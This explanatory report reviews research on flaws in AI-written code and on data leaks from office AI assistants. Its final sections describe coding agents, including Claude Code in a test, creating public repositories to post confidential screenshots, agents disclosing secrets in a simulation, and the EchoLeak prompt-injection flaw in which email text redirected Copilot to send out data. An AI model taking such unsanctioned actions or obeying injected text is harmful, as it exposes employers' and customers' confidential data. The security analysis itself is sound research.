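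COBALT flagged 55.8% of the programs as containing a flaw. The rate was 87% for integer arithmetic, 67% for memory allocation, 56% for handling input, 44% for passwords and logins, and 25% for cryptography. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had 48% of its programs flagged, and the worst, GPT-4o, had 62%. The solver proved 1,055 findings, so at most 30% of the programs contain a proven flaw. The other programs were flagged by pattern matching, which ordinary scanners also use.

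Blain and Noiseux also tested six standard tools on an earlier set of 250 programs. The solver had proved flaws in 90 of these, and the six tools together flagged only two of the 90, both because of a different risky instruction in the same code. This is probably partly because the standard tools miss a common flaw, and partly because COBALT counts something as a flaw that other tools are designed not to flag. CodeQL, one of the six, generally looks for a path by which an outsider's input could reach the dangerous calculation. COBALT lets the number take any value, so its proof shows that a large enough number would cause an overflow, but not that anyone could supply one. For example, the overflow can't happen if the rest of the program never handles more than 500 items.

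The proofs of overflow also assume 32-bit arithmetic. Most current computers calculate memory sizes with 64-bit numbers, which can hold far larger results, so some of the proven overflows would not occur on them. Blain and Noiseux built working demonstrations for seven findings, six of which caused real faults. But they selected the seven themselves, so this doesn't show what share of the 1,055 would work in practice.

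They are also the founders of Cobalt AI and, like Veracode, graded the models with their own checker. They left out the most capable models available at the time, such as Claude Opus, and tested mostly cheaper or older ones. Their study is good evidence that ordinary scanners can miss real weaknesses in code, but 55.8% is not a reliable estimate of how often current models write exploitable code.

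### Comparison with human code

A high failure rate does not show that AI makes software less safe, because people write insecure code too. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) directly compared AI code with nearly 800,000 functions that people had written in Python, Java and C, taken from more than 34,000 open-source projects. OpenAI's GPT models, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder wrote versions of each function from its docstring, a programmer's short description of it. The researchers ran the same scanners on the human and AI versions.

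In Python and Java, the AI code had more security findings than the human code, and more severe ones. In C, the human code had more high-severity memory findings. The AI functions were about half as long as the human ones and had about half as many branches. Shorter functions have fewer places for a flaw, which may explain part of the result in C but makes the Python and Java results look worse for the models.

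The C result may be compatible with the 67% failure rate that Blain and Noiseux found for memory allocation, despite the apparent conflict. Blain and Noiseux had no human code for comparison, and Improta and colleagues used Semgrep to find security flaws. Semgrep was among the six tools that Blain and Noiseux tested, and it flagged only two of their 87 C programs, neither for an overflow. AI-written C may therefore contain many overflows and still have fewer of the flaws that Semgrep detects than human-written C. Human-written C may also contain many overflows, which this comparison would not reveal.

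The comparison somewhat favored the human programmers. Their functions came from projects where they knew the rest of the program and had probably revised and corrected the code over time. The models had only the docstring, and a person given only that might also have written worse code.

The three model families are also older than the tools now in use. Improta and colleagues tried a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks, and their scanner reported security problems in about a third. They had picked those tasks from the functions most prone to problems, so a third is not a typical rate. The study supports only the conclusion that these models wrote less secure Python and Java code than the open-source programmers whose functions they were meant to reproduce.

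### Scripts for office workers

Employees who are not programmers can now ask a chatbot to write a small program that automates a chore. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini to each write three such scripts: one to collect prices from a website, one to email a list of people, and one to sort new files into folders. Claude Code reviewed the nine scripts and reported 45 security flaws, which came down to 17 types after it removed duplicates. Nine of the 17 types appeared in code from all three chatbots.

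These scripts resemble the tools that organisations call low-risk, but they often run with all the permissions of the employee who starts them. One of the flaws, path traversal, can let someone who controls a file name or a setting direct the script to folders it shouldn't access. A file sorter with this flaw could move or overwrite anything the employee can. Small scripts also often don't get a formal review, so nobody may check for this flaw.

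The count of 45 is almost meaningless, though, because Kahn and Hastings told Claude Code to list no more than five flaws per script, and it listed exactly five for each of the nine. A script with five flaws would have scored the same as one with fifty, so the totals can't show whether one chatbot writes safer code than another. A model told to look for flaws may also tend to fill the list. Some of Claude Code's findings, such as unused code and a missing time limit on web requests, are closer to poor workmanship than to security holes.

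Kahn and Hastings recorded the AI reviewer's findings unchanged and acknowledge that such a review is not equivalent to an expert's. They chose an AI reviewer because an office worker who gets code from a chatbot is likely to have a chatbot check it too. That is reasonable for a study of what office workers would see, but it doesn't establish how many of the flaws an attacker could use. The study identifies a plausible problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

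### Asking for secure code

Veracode's prompts never mention security, so an obvious remedy is to ask for secure code. Andročec tested this by having two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, build web applications from 100 written specifications. Each agent built every application twice, once from the plain specification and once with an added paragraph of security requirements, which made 400 applications in total. The requirements included protection against SQL injection and cross-site scripting, strong password storage, access controls and several other measures. Scanners checked the code of all 400 applications and probed those that ran. Andročec excluded 832 of the 7,553 findings as probable false alarms, which left 6,721.

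The paragraph reduced the findings from about 20 per application to between 13 and 14, and it worked about equally well with both agents. High-severity findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54. The estimated reduction was about 40% in simpler applications and between 26% and 30% in more complex ones, though the data do not firmly establish that difference. The main drawback was that the agents took longer, with the median time per application rising from 180 to 350 seconds for Claude Code and from 129 to 168 seconds for Codex CLI.

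But the total number of high-severity findings rose from 301 to 398. To meet the security requirements, the agents installed more packages, which are ready-made pieces of software written by other people. The average rose from about three per application to more than six, and serious published warnings about known flaws in these packages rose from 198 to 344. Some of the added packages were unnecessary. Of 38 applications whose specifications didn't include user accounts or logins, 36 got a package for logins or sessions when the prompt included the security paragraph, compared with 17 when it didn't. The number of serious warnings per package did not increase, so the total rose because the agents installed more packages, not because they chose worse ones.

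Three packages accounted for all the serious warnings tied to newly added software. Other packages do the same jobs without bringing in the vulnerable components, and the 12 applications that used only these had no serious warnings. Naming suitable packages in the prompt might therefore keep the benefit and avoid most of the serious warnings. Andročec noticed this pattern only after analysing the results, and 12 applications are too few to confirm it.

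A scanner reported these findings, and Andročec did not confirm that anyone could exploit them. Most of the reduction was in findings about basic settings, such as missing security headers and cookie options. The added paragraph also made the agents build more features, so the experiment can't separate the effect of asking for security from the effect of a longer, more detailed prompt. The counts per application can't be compared with Veracode's pass rates, because one application can have dozens of findings.

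Blain and Noiseux found a much smaller effect. They reran 50 prompts on five models, adding an instruction to follow good security practice and guard against integer overflow. The average share of flawed programs fell from 64.8% to 60.8%, an average of two programs per model. Mistral Large improved by 12 percentage points and GPT-4o by 8, while Llama 3.3 got slightly worse. Memory-allocation flaws hardly changed, even though the instruction mentioned overflow.

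In the BaxBench benchmark, models write the server side of a web application for each of 392 tasks. Andročec reports that in a test of 11 models, roughly half of the working programs were open to attack. A general reminder about security helped reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, but not the others. This fits Veracode's October 2025 results, in which GPT-5 scored 70% and GPT-5-chat, a version without reasoning, scored 52%. Veracode suggests that reasoning may act as a kind of internal review, though its average advantage in July 2026 was only five points.

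A separate review might catch flaws that an instruction does not prevent. Blain and Noiseux asked models for a security review of 89 of the models' own programs, all with proven flaws, and the models identified 70 as vulnerable. Because every program had a flaw, a model that called all code vulnerable would have had a perfect score, and the result does not show how many false alarms a firm would face.

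Andročec argues that the results are mixed because a security instruction helps most when an agent builds a whole application from nothing and has to choose its settings. In an existing program, those settings are already in place. SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 requests to add features to real open-source projects, gives this view some support. Only 11.8% of the strongest agent's solutions were secure, and hints about the likely vulnerability did not solve the problem. A firm that adds a standard security paragraph to every prompt should therefore expect less benefit when its coding assistant changes software that customers already use.

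## Do the flaws in AI-written code reach software in use?

Some flaws in AI-written code do reach software in use. By 24 March 2026, researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology had traced 78 published vulnerabilities to AI-written code, and one of them thinks the true number is several times higher. For such a flaw to do harm, a programmer has to accept the code, reviewers have to miss the flaw, someone has to release the software, and an attacker has to find and exploit the flaw. Experiments cover the first step fairly well. There is less evidence for each later step, and the studies don't cover attacks.

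### What programmers accept

Test pass rates measure code that a model writes on its own. A programmer might notice a bad suggestion and rewrite it, or might trust the tool and skip a check. Researchers have to watch programmers use these tools to find out which happens more often.

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people six short programming tasks related to security. Two-thirds of the participants were undergraduates and 15% were professionals. The researchers randomly assigned 33 of them to use an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and the other 14 worked without one. Everyone could search the web. The researchers dropped one task because its wording was too vague and graded the answers to the other five by hand. The table shows the share of answers they judged secure.

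| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message to prove who sent it (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one permitted folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a student to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text (C) | 21% | 14% |

The group with the assistant did worse on four of the five tasks. But the other group was so small that one person changes its percentage by seven points, which makes the results for individual tasks fragile. On the database task, Perry and colleagues write that 36% of the people with the assistant left an opening for SQL injection, compared with 7% of the others, and they call the difference statistically significant. But their results table classes the answers of 21% of the others as insecure, and with that figure the difference could easily be due to chance.

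After adjusting for training and experience, the odds of a secure answer across all five tasks were about half as high with the assistant. The p-value was 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The abstract's claim that people with the assistant wrote "significantly less secure code" is a little stronger than the combined result supports, although the direction of the effect is fairly consistent.

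The findings on confidence may matter more. On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Within the assisted group, the people who trusted the tool least did best. On the folder task, those with secure answers gave it an average trust score of 1.5, while those with insecure answers gave it 4.0. People had heavily edited the assistant's output in 87% of the secure answers.

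In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) found a much smaller effect. Their 58 participants, nearly all students, had two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping-list program in C. Half got suggestions from a Codex model as they typed. Three of the researchers then read all the submissions together, without knowing which group each came from, and marked the flaws.

Per line of code, the assisted group had slightly fewer severe flaws than the control group. The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate a rate up to 10% higher than the control group's. They could rule out a larger increase for code that compiled (p = 0.04), but not quite for code that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06).

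The assisted students also produced more functions that compiled, 204 compared with 139 in the control group. The two groups had about the same number of severe flaws per function (2.2 and 2.1), so the assisted group's functions contained more severe flaws in total, 451 compared with 290. An assistant that writes code no worse than its user's can still increase the number of flaws by increasing the amount of code.

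The assisted students typed 63% of their flaws themselves, and 36% came from suggestions, which is close to each source's share of the code. But some flaws did spread through the tool. Of the 24 students who ended up with one particular memory error, 17 first saw it in a suggestion.

The two studies conflict less than their headlines do. Sandoval and colleagues tested only C, the one language in which Perry and colleagues found no clear effect. Perry and colleagues' worse results came from Python and JavaScript. Both studies mostly tested students and used models from 2022, which are long outdated.

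### A newer study with professionals

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested 44 professional developers recruited on a freelancing site. Each developer did one Java task with GitHub Copilot and a different one without it. The tasks were to open a secure connection to a server and to let a desktop program count the unread messages in a Gmail account, with the owner's permission. The researchers told the developers that their code would be graded for security as well as function.

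Copilot made the developers faster and, on the harder task, much more likely to succeed. Of the 22 developers with Copilot, 20 got the Gmail program working, in 23 minutes on average, compared with 10 of the 22 without it, in 62 minutes. But none of the 44 developers wrote a fully secure solution to either task. On the connection task, 19 of the 22 developers without Copilot and 18 of the 22 with it chose an outdated version of the security protocol or didn't specify one. Nobody in either group made the program check that the server's name matched its certificate, so an attacker could have posed as the server.

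Because no one wrote a secure program, the study could not have shown that Copilot lowered the share of secure programs. It does show that a more modern assistant cannot be relied on to add the security measures its user forgot. It also repeats the pattern from the shopping-list study. Twice as many people finished a working Gmail program with Copilot as without it, and working programs are more likely to be released.

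Only two of the 44 developers deliberately raised security with Copilot. One told it to act as a security expert. The code it first produced still accepted any certificate, but Copilot corrected this when the developer asked it to double-check. The other asked for a security review, received sensible advice about storing access tokens, and handed in the code unchanged. In a survey after each task, developers admitted that their solution was insecure in only 11 of 88 cases. Using Copilot made no significant difference to how often they admitted this, so the overconfidence that Perry and colleagues saw may come less from AI than from a general tendency among programmers.

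The Copilot in this study ran on GPT-4o, which is also well behind current models, and the developers mostly used it for suggestions and chat. An agent that writes a whole feature leaves its user with fewer lines to think about. The 15 professional engineers in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) had come to consider security when they reviewed code and less while they wrote it, which seems to be a shift in the same direction. Their years of experience without AI did not reliably predict how well they did.

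### What review catches

Reviews of AI-written code may not be good enough for programmers to leave security to them. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) quotes an industry report in which 96% of developers said they did not fully trust AI-written code, yet fewer than half said they consistently verified it. Developers may not describe their own habits accurately, and their answers don't account for what a second reviewer or a scanner might catch later.

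Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) made the most ambitious attempt to measure whether flaws in AI-written code reach software in use, in *AI Code in the Wild*. They collected changes from 2022 to mid-2025 in the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, along with more than 7,000 code changes linked to entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. In the abstract, they report that when review is shallow, AI-introduced flaws last longer, stay exposed to the network and spread to more files and projects. The paper gives no figures for this claim and doesn't define shallow review. The claim is plausible, but for now it should be treated as a hypothesis.

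The rest of the study depends on a program that predicts whether AI wrote a file. Wang and colleagues combined five existing detectors, most of them designed for ordinary prose. If the most cautious detector reports over 90% confidence that a file is AI-written, the program accepts that result. Otherwise, it uses a vote of all five. The researchers tested the program on human code from 2008 to 2010, before AI models could write code, and on code they had asked 11 models to write. It was correct about 72% of the time.

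The program is not accurate enough to identify AI-written files in the GitHub projects. Its published accuracy figures imply that it mistakes about 29% of human-written files for AI-written ones. It labelled 25% of the projects' Java files and 27% of their C files as AI-written, less than the 29% expected if humans had written them all. It also attributed between 60% and 68% of contributions in 2022 to AI, although Copilot went on general release only in June of that year and ChatGPT came out near the end of it. The program may well be picking up some other feature of modern code, such as tidy formatting.

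The paper also gives two different accounts of where AI code concentrates. According to the abstract, it is mostly in tests, documentation and boilerplate, while people still write most of the core logic. In the detailed results, the AI share is 39% for documentation, 34% for core logic, 22% for tests and 10% for configuration files. If the detailed results are right, AI writes more of the core logic than the abstract suggests.

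Wang and colleagues attribute more than three-quarters of the vulnerabilities to people. They found no significant difference in severity, with a median score of 7.0 out of 10 for AI-introduced flaws and 7.1 for human ones. Attackers could reach 87% of the AI flaws over a network, compared with 81% of the human ones. A detector that mixes up the two groups will tend to hide real differences between them, so the similar severity scores are weak evidence that the flaws are equally serious.

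### Files that name their AI author

A simpler method is to look for code whose author says AI wrote it. Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched GitHub in February 2024 for phrases such as "by ChatGPT" or "using GitHub Copilot". They started with 82,413 files and removed duplicates, text files and files in languages they could not scan well. This left 7,703 files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, over 90% of them attributed to ChatGPT. They then discarded 586 files in which the phrase was not in a comment, often because the search had matched the word "from" in an instruction to load other software.

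The scanner CodeQL found at least one listed weakness in 861 of the remaining 7,117 files, or 12.1%. That figure covers all three languages, although *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) cites it in a sentence about Python. For Python alone, the rate was 16% to 18.5%, depending on the tool. It was about 9% for JavaScript and 2.5% to 7% for TypeScript, excluding two tools with only a few dozen files between them.

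These rates are far below Veracode's 38% to 45%, as expected, because Schreiber and Tippe studied whatever code people had published, much of which had no bearing on security. A smaller study of GitHub projects by Fu and colleagues, which Mousavi and colleagues summarise, found weaknesses in about 30% of AI-written snippets. That is about two and a half times the rate Schreiber and Tippe found on GitHub, which shows how much the results depend on the choice of files and scanners.

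The 12.1% could be too low, because CodeQL misses some real flaws, as Blain and Noiseux showed. It could also be too high, because Schreiber and Tippe treated everything below the attribution comment as AI-written. The first flaw typically appeared 43 lines below the comment, where a person might have written the code. They also had no human-written files for comparison, and they suspect that people who credit ChatGPT in a comment are more often students or beginners than professionals under deadline.

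Neither study quite establishes that flaws in AI-written code reach software in use. A public repository may hold code that nobody has ever run, such as a homework exercise. The 1,000 most popular projects do have many users, but the researchers could not reliably tell whether a person or an AI wrote the code in them.

### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* is a public tracker that starts with flaws already found in released software and looks for those linked to AI tools. Between 1 May 2025 and 24 March 2026, it covered 46,831 security advisories and linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI tools, rating 43 of them critical or high severity. One entry is a flaw from Claude Code that let someone without an account gain administrator rights in a program called MyTube.

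According to its methods page, the Vibe Security Radar tracker starts with the change that fixed a flaw and uses the project's history to find the earlier change that introduced it. It then looks for the signatures that some AI tools leave in the record of a change. Finally, a language model examines the vulnerability and judges whether the AI-written code caused it.

This gives much better evidence of authorship than guessing from style, but it misses a lot:

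- Only 24% of the advisories came with a fix, so the method has nothing to work from in the other three-quarters. The 78 are about 0.7% of the advisories that the tracker could trace.
- Many programmers remove the signatures, and code pasted from a chat window never had one.
- Software that a firm writes for its own use rarely gets a public advisory. Much of what internal coding assistants produce is therefore outside the count altogether.

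*Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, in The Register, reports that Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, called the count a lower bound in an email when it stood at 74. His example was OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that appears to be largely AI-written. It had more than 300 security advisories, but the team could confirm AI involvement in only about 20. From projects like this, he estimated that the real number was five to ten times the count, or about 370 to 740. This is an informed guess, because OpenClaw may be an extreme case and the estimate would fall if most projects kept their AI signatures.

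The count rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. That leaves only about 20 for the previous eight months. More people were using agents, and an agent that records its own changes is easier to trace than autocomplete. People may also have been searching harder for flaws, which would raise the count even if the code stayed the same. The increase therefore doesn't show that AI-written code became six times more dangerous in a quarter.

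None of this shows that an attacker has used one of these flaws. A severity rating estimates how bad an attack could be, and the tracker's entries describe the flaw, the tool and the language, but not any attacks. The entries also don't show how many people run the software, so a hobby project counts as much as a program that thousands of organisations depend on.

An attack of this kind would be difficult to confirm. Investigators would have to identify the exact flaw that the attacker used, and someone would then have to establish who or what wrote that code, perhaps years earlier. Victims urgently need to find the flaw, but they have hardly any reason to trace its origin. The lack of confirmed cases could therefore mean that there have been none, or that there have been quite a few that nobody has recognised.

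### Can AI repair the flaws as fast as it writes them?

The same models can also find and fix flaws, which is the strongest reason to think the net effect might be small. Surikov tested four of Anthropic's Claude models on 26 Python tasks chosen as likely to produce nine serious kinds of flaw. One model wrote each program and a second reviewed it. Software then added background on the weaknesses the reviewer had reported, including examples of real vulnerabilities. The first model used the review and this background to repair its program. Surikov ran all the tasks ten times for each model and used two ordinary scanners to count the findings before and after the repairs.

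The scanners' findings fell by 9% to 54%, depending on the model. Opus 4.8, which improved least, had written the cleanest code to begin with. When Surikov also gave the models the scanners' findings, the number of findings fell by 29% to 69%, or 57% on average, and 65% to 75% of the programs had none left.

Between 15% and 22% of repairs also added at least one type of finding that the code did not have before. The overall reductions already account for these additions, but a firm that scanned only before the repair would miss them.

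The larger reductions probably overstate how well the method works, because in that version the models saw the findings of the same two scanners that were then used to grade their code. Surikov also measured only security findings and the stability of results. The repaired programs weren't tested to see if they still worked, which matters because a model can remove a flaw by removing the feature that contains it.

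Mousavi and colleagues reopened 38 of their developers' Copilot sessions and added a single request to improve the code in line with good security practice, which is closer to what a busy programmer might do. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 outdated or unspecified protocol versions and 42% of the missing checks on the server's name. In the Gmail programs, it warned about secrets stored in plain text but did not properly fix any of the flaws. Hardly any of the developers had made such a request themselves, though it would have improved many of their programs.

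It is unknown whether repair keeps pace with new vulnerabilities across all software. Of the sources here, only Wang and colleagues tried to compare the two directly, and their results conflict. In every language they compared, AI's share of newly introduced vulnerabilities is higher than its share of fixes, by 0.4 percentage points in Rust and 7.6 in C#. But they also describe AI's repair rate as higher than its introduction rate for most of the period, and as growing faster in 2025. Their detector is wrong more than a quarter of the time, so neither result can settle the question.

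The answer depends partly on how much more code programmers produce. If a firm adds automatic repair and gets the full 57% reduction that Surikov measured, but its programmers also produce 2.3 times as much code of the same kind, it will release about as many flaws as before. An increase of that size is plausible, since Copilot doubled the number of developers who finished the Gmail task. A firm whose output rises by only a fifth would release about half as many flaws as before.

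Fixing a flaw before release protects every customer. Once the software is in use, a fix protects only those who install the update, and publishing it shows attackers where to look in the copies that haven't been updated. All 78 of the tracker's vulnerabilities were fixed after release, because the tracker can trace a flaw only once somebody has published a fix.

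## How do summarisers and office assistants leak confidential data?

Office AI tools leak confidential data in four ways: staff give a tool material it should not have, the tool shows material to the wrong person, text from an outsider redirects the tool, or the tool publishes material while doing an ordinary task. The first and last have caused real losses. The best-documented cases of the other two are faults in a Microsoft product that the company has since fixed, and there is no public evidence that outsiders took anything through them.

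A real loss here means confidential data left its owner's control, even if nobody is known to have misused it. A demonstrated flaw is a weakness that someone has shown to exist but that nobody is known to have used to steal data. A simulation tests real AI models in an invented company. Much of the evidence of all three kinds comes from companies that sell protection against leaks.

### Staff give the tool data it should not have

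The best-known case is Samsung's. In spring 2023, soon after the company's semiconductor business had allowed staff to use ChatGPT, Korean media reported that employees had pasted confidential source code into it and that one had submitted a record of an internal meeting to generate minutes. In May, Samsung restricted generative AI tools on company devices. The incidents were a loss of confidentiality because the material ended up on the servers of OpenAI, which could at that time train its models on ordinary customers' conversations. There is no public evidence that a competitor obtained the code.

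ChatGPT worked as designed, and nobody broke in. Writing up minutes is about as harmless as an AI tool's purpose can be, so a risk rating based on purpose would have put this use in the lowest tier.

Pasting the same code today should do less damage if the employee uses a business account that keeps the firm's data out of training. A personal account may not have that protection.

Zscaler, a security company whose customers route their internet traffic through its cloud, analysed 989.3 billion AI transactions from 2025. *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* (Palmer, 2026) summarises the findings. AI applications received 18,033 terabytes of data, and transfers of company data rose 93% from the previous year. Grammarly, which corrects people's writing, accounted for 38% of the transfers and ChatGPT for 21%. The 93% figure covers all company data, although the headline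 refers only to sensitive data. Grammarly's large share suggests that employees send much of this data without deciding to upload it, because a writing assistant usually checks text as they type.

Data loss prevention (DLP) alerts are a better guide to sensitive uploads. DLP software inspects data leaving a firm and can warn about or block anything that matches a rule, such as a row of digits that looks like a bank card number. Zscaler counted more than 410 million DLP rule violations involving ChatGPT, up 99% in a year, and more than 242 million involving the coding assistant Codium, up 100%. The material included financial records, personal data, source code and health data.

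Those counts are hard to interpret. The two tools' 652 million violations come to about one for every 1,500 AI transactions that Zscaler analysed. But a transaction may be any request that the software makes in the background, so the share of messages with sensitive content could be much higher. Some rules will have matched harmless text, and where a rule blocked the upload, nothing leaked. Violations also grew at about the same rate as the total flow of data, which may simply mean that staff used AI twice as much and were about as careless as before.

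Other sellers' figures are even less usable. Cyberhaven, a data security company, advertises the figure 39.7% with two different meanings. In its datasheet, *Know What Your AI Agents Do With Data*, the figure is the share of AI interactions that touch sensitive data. Elsewhere, the company describes it as the share of sensitive-data interactions that involve data employees should not be sharing. Under the first meaning, 397 of every 1,000 interactions touch sensitive data, whether or not anyone did anything wrong. Under the second, if 200 of the 1,000 touch sensitive data, about 79 involve data employees should not have shared.

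### The tool shows data to the wrong person

An office assistant normally searches with its user's permissions, so it can draw on any file the user could open, which in many firms is far more than the user has ever looked at. Suppose a manager saves a list of planned redundancies in a folder that an old setting leaves open to the whole company. Nobody finds the list because nobody knows where to look. Then an employee asks the new search assistant what is happening to the Leeds office, and the answer includes the list, even though the assistant has followed the firm's permissions exactly.

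The problem is worse if the assistant has its own account with wider access than its users have. Cyberhaven's *Governing the Autonomous Enterprise*, a sales paper, warns that an agent that can read a file system may reveal confidential information to people who could not open the source. It also cites a survey by the market researcher IDC in which only 32% of respondents had more than 75% of their sensitive data mapped and monitored. That suggests many firms would struggle to locate files such as the redundancy list before an assistant accessed them, but it doesn't show how often such leaks happen.

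Firms can add a second defence by putting a sensitivity label on an email or file and setting a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that stops the assistant from processing anything with that label. In early 2026, this defence failed in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. In a notice quoted by Windows Central, Microsoft acknowledged that Copilot's chat was summarising emails "even though these email messages have a sensitivity label applied" and the customer had set up a DLP rule.

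Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, according to Telkom University's *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information*. In an advisory of 3 February, quoted on the same page, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Inboxes were unaffected, but TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that the sent folder presumably holds whole threads, including other people's messages.

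Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) reports that Microsoft confirmed the fault on 18 February and said it had deployed a fix worldwide. Microsoft also said that nobody had seen data they were not already authorised to see, which is plausible because the two folders hold mail that the user has written. Intelligibberish's claim that Copilot gave summaries of protected content "to anyone who asked" therefore seems too strong.

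The fault occurred in a product that customers were using, but there's no evidence that it revealed anything to an outsider or the wrong colleague. It could still have mattered because, as Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* explains, firms use these labels to block automated tools. A law firm, for example, might have promised a client that no AI would process its papers. Someone could also paste a summary of a labelled email into a new, unlabelled document.

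The case weakens the argument that other security controls will protect a firm from an AI tool rated low-risk. Customers had configured a suitable control, but it failed because of a mistake in the supplier's code. A higher risk rating might not have helped, though. A firm that reviewed Copilot thoroughly before the fault appeared would have found the control in place and could reasonably have concluded that its confidential emails were safe.

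### Text in an email redirects the tool

A more dangerous flaw in the same product, known as EchoLeak, became public in June 2025. Aim Security, an AI security company, had discovered that an outsider could use prompt injection to make Copilot send out an organisation's data without any employee clicking on anything.

Copilot is designed to have wide access. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* says this includes emails, Teams chats, and documents stored in OneDrive and SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing services. An attacker with no account at the firm might therefore have obtained contracts, salary files or passwords sent between colleagues, depending on what the targeted employee could open.

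Microsoft classified the flaw as critical, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Its severity score was 9.3 out of 10. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft fixed it without customers having to do anything and said that nobody had exploited it in the wild. The flaw's record in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA entered "none" for exploitation, but judged that attackers could automate the attack and that its technical impact would be "total".

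EchoLeak is thus a demonstrated flaw that is not known to have caused any loss. CISA recorded its assessment on 14 June 2025, three days after the flaw became public, so it doesn't account for any evidence that emerged later. Customers would also have had trouble checking whether they had been attacked, because the attack required no click and the vulnerable service ran on Microsoft's computers.

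Microsoft could repair this particular flaw, but nobody has a general fix for prompt injection. Language models have no equivalent of the strict separation between command and data that prevents SQL injection. Developers can mark which parts of the input are commands and which are data, and train the model to follow only the instructions from its user. This makes mistakes rarer but does not rule them out.

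Filters that look for suspicious text have a related weakness. They cannot delete every request, because ordinary emails contain many that a summary should include, such as a client's "please send the figures by Friday". They have to distinguish requests meant for the employee from those meant for the tool, and a sender can phrase either kind in countless ways.

Attackers can also try repeatedly with almost no extra effort. Suppose a defence stops 99% of attempts, and an attacker emails 300 employees. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Real attempts are not independent, because a filter that stops an email once will probably stop identical copies. An attacker who varies the text will get closer to 95%.

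Current tools don't seem to be near 99%. In a 2026 review of 100 agents in use, only 11% withstood a single hostile document, according to Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026). Coding agents and agents that operate a computer were the most exposed. Not all of the other 89% would lose data, because the damage depends on what each agent can read and do.

Data can leave this way only if a tool can read confidential material, take in text from outsiders and send something out. The invented firm's meeting summariser had all three abilities by June. Removing any one would close this route. An email summariser needs the first two to do its job, so the practical option is usually to restrict what it can send.

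### The tool publishes data while doing its job

An AI tool can also leak data with no attacker and no fault in its software. In September 2026, Glow, a company that sells protection for employees' computers, reported that developers' coding agents had been posting internal screenshots publicly. Glow's *PixelLeak* counts more than 13,000 images in over 900 GitHub repositories, from developers at more than 300 organisations. Corvin (2026), in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*, puts the number of organisations at 343, though they include a manufacturer and a travel company as well as tech firms.

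The leaks came from a routine office task. Developers asked agents to change how a screen looked, summarise the change and attach screenshots for the colleagues who would review it. GitHub lets people attach images to a review through a web browser, but agents work by typing commands, and GitHub has no command for attaching images. Some agents got around this by putting the screenshots in a new public repository, where anyone could see them, and linking to them from the review.

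At one manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, the pictures showed a utility company's billing records. At a financial services firm, they showed the internal console for moving money, including a withdrawal screen for a named institutional client. At a software vendor, agents began posting screenshots in early July, and within a week more than a dozen had saved the method as a skill, a set of instructions stored for reuse. They went on to upload more than a thousand images and recordings, some showing features weeks or months from release.

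The firms' existing controls covered the wrong places. In 93% of cases, the images were in a repository under an employee's own username, so an audit of the company's GitHub account would not have found them. Many scanners also read only text and can't detect a customer's name in a picture. The manufacturer's images were still online when Glow contacted the company. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that Glow began notifying organisations on 9 September.

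To check the cause, Glow gave Claude Code, running the Opus 5 model, a similar task on a private copy of Minesweeper. The agent found that reviewers couldn't see images stored in the private repository, so it created a public one to hold them. In the part of its written reasoning that Glow published, the agent worked out how to make the images visible to reviewers but didn't consider who else would see them.

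The screenshot leak is the clearest real loss in this section, since confidential images were on the open internet. Whether any outsider downloaded them is unknown. Glow has a product to sell, and it did not name the organisations, so others cannot easily check its examples. It's also unclear how often the agents, rather than developers, chose to publish the screenshots this way. At about a third of the organisations, developers were running gitshot, a small open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. Glow says agents found this tool by themselves at several large organisations, but some developers elsewhere may have chosen it. Where they did, the leaks would be ordinary human mistakes that an agent repeated faster.

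### How often agents disclose secrets in simulations

The screenshot count includes only leaks, so it doesn't show how often agents do such tasks safely. Simulations can measure this, at least for invented companies. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) describes Cyberhaven's test of five models in a simulated marketing department. Cyberhaven told each agent to write and publish a report on six months of product performance, and gave it internal documents that included confidential board papers and customer data. In 87 of 100 runs, confidential information became public.

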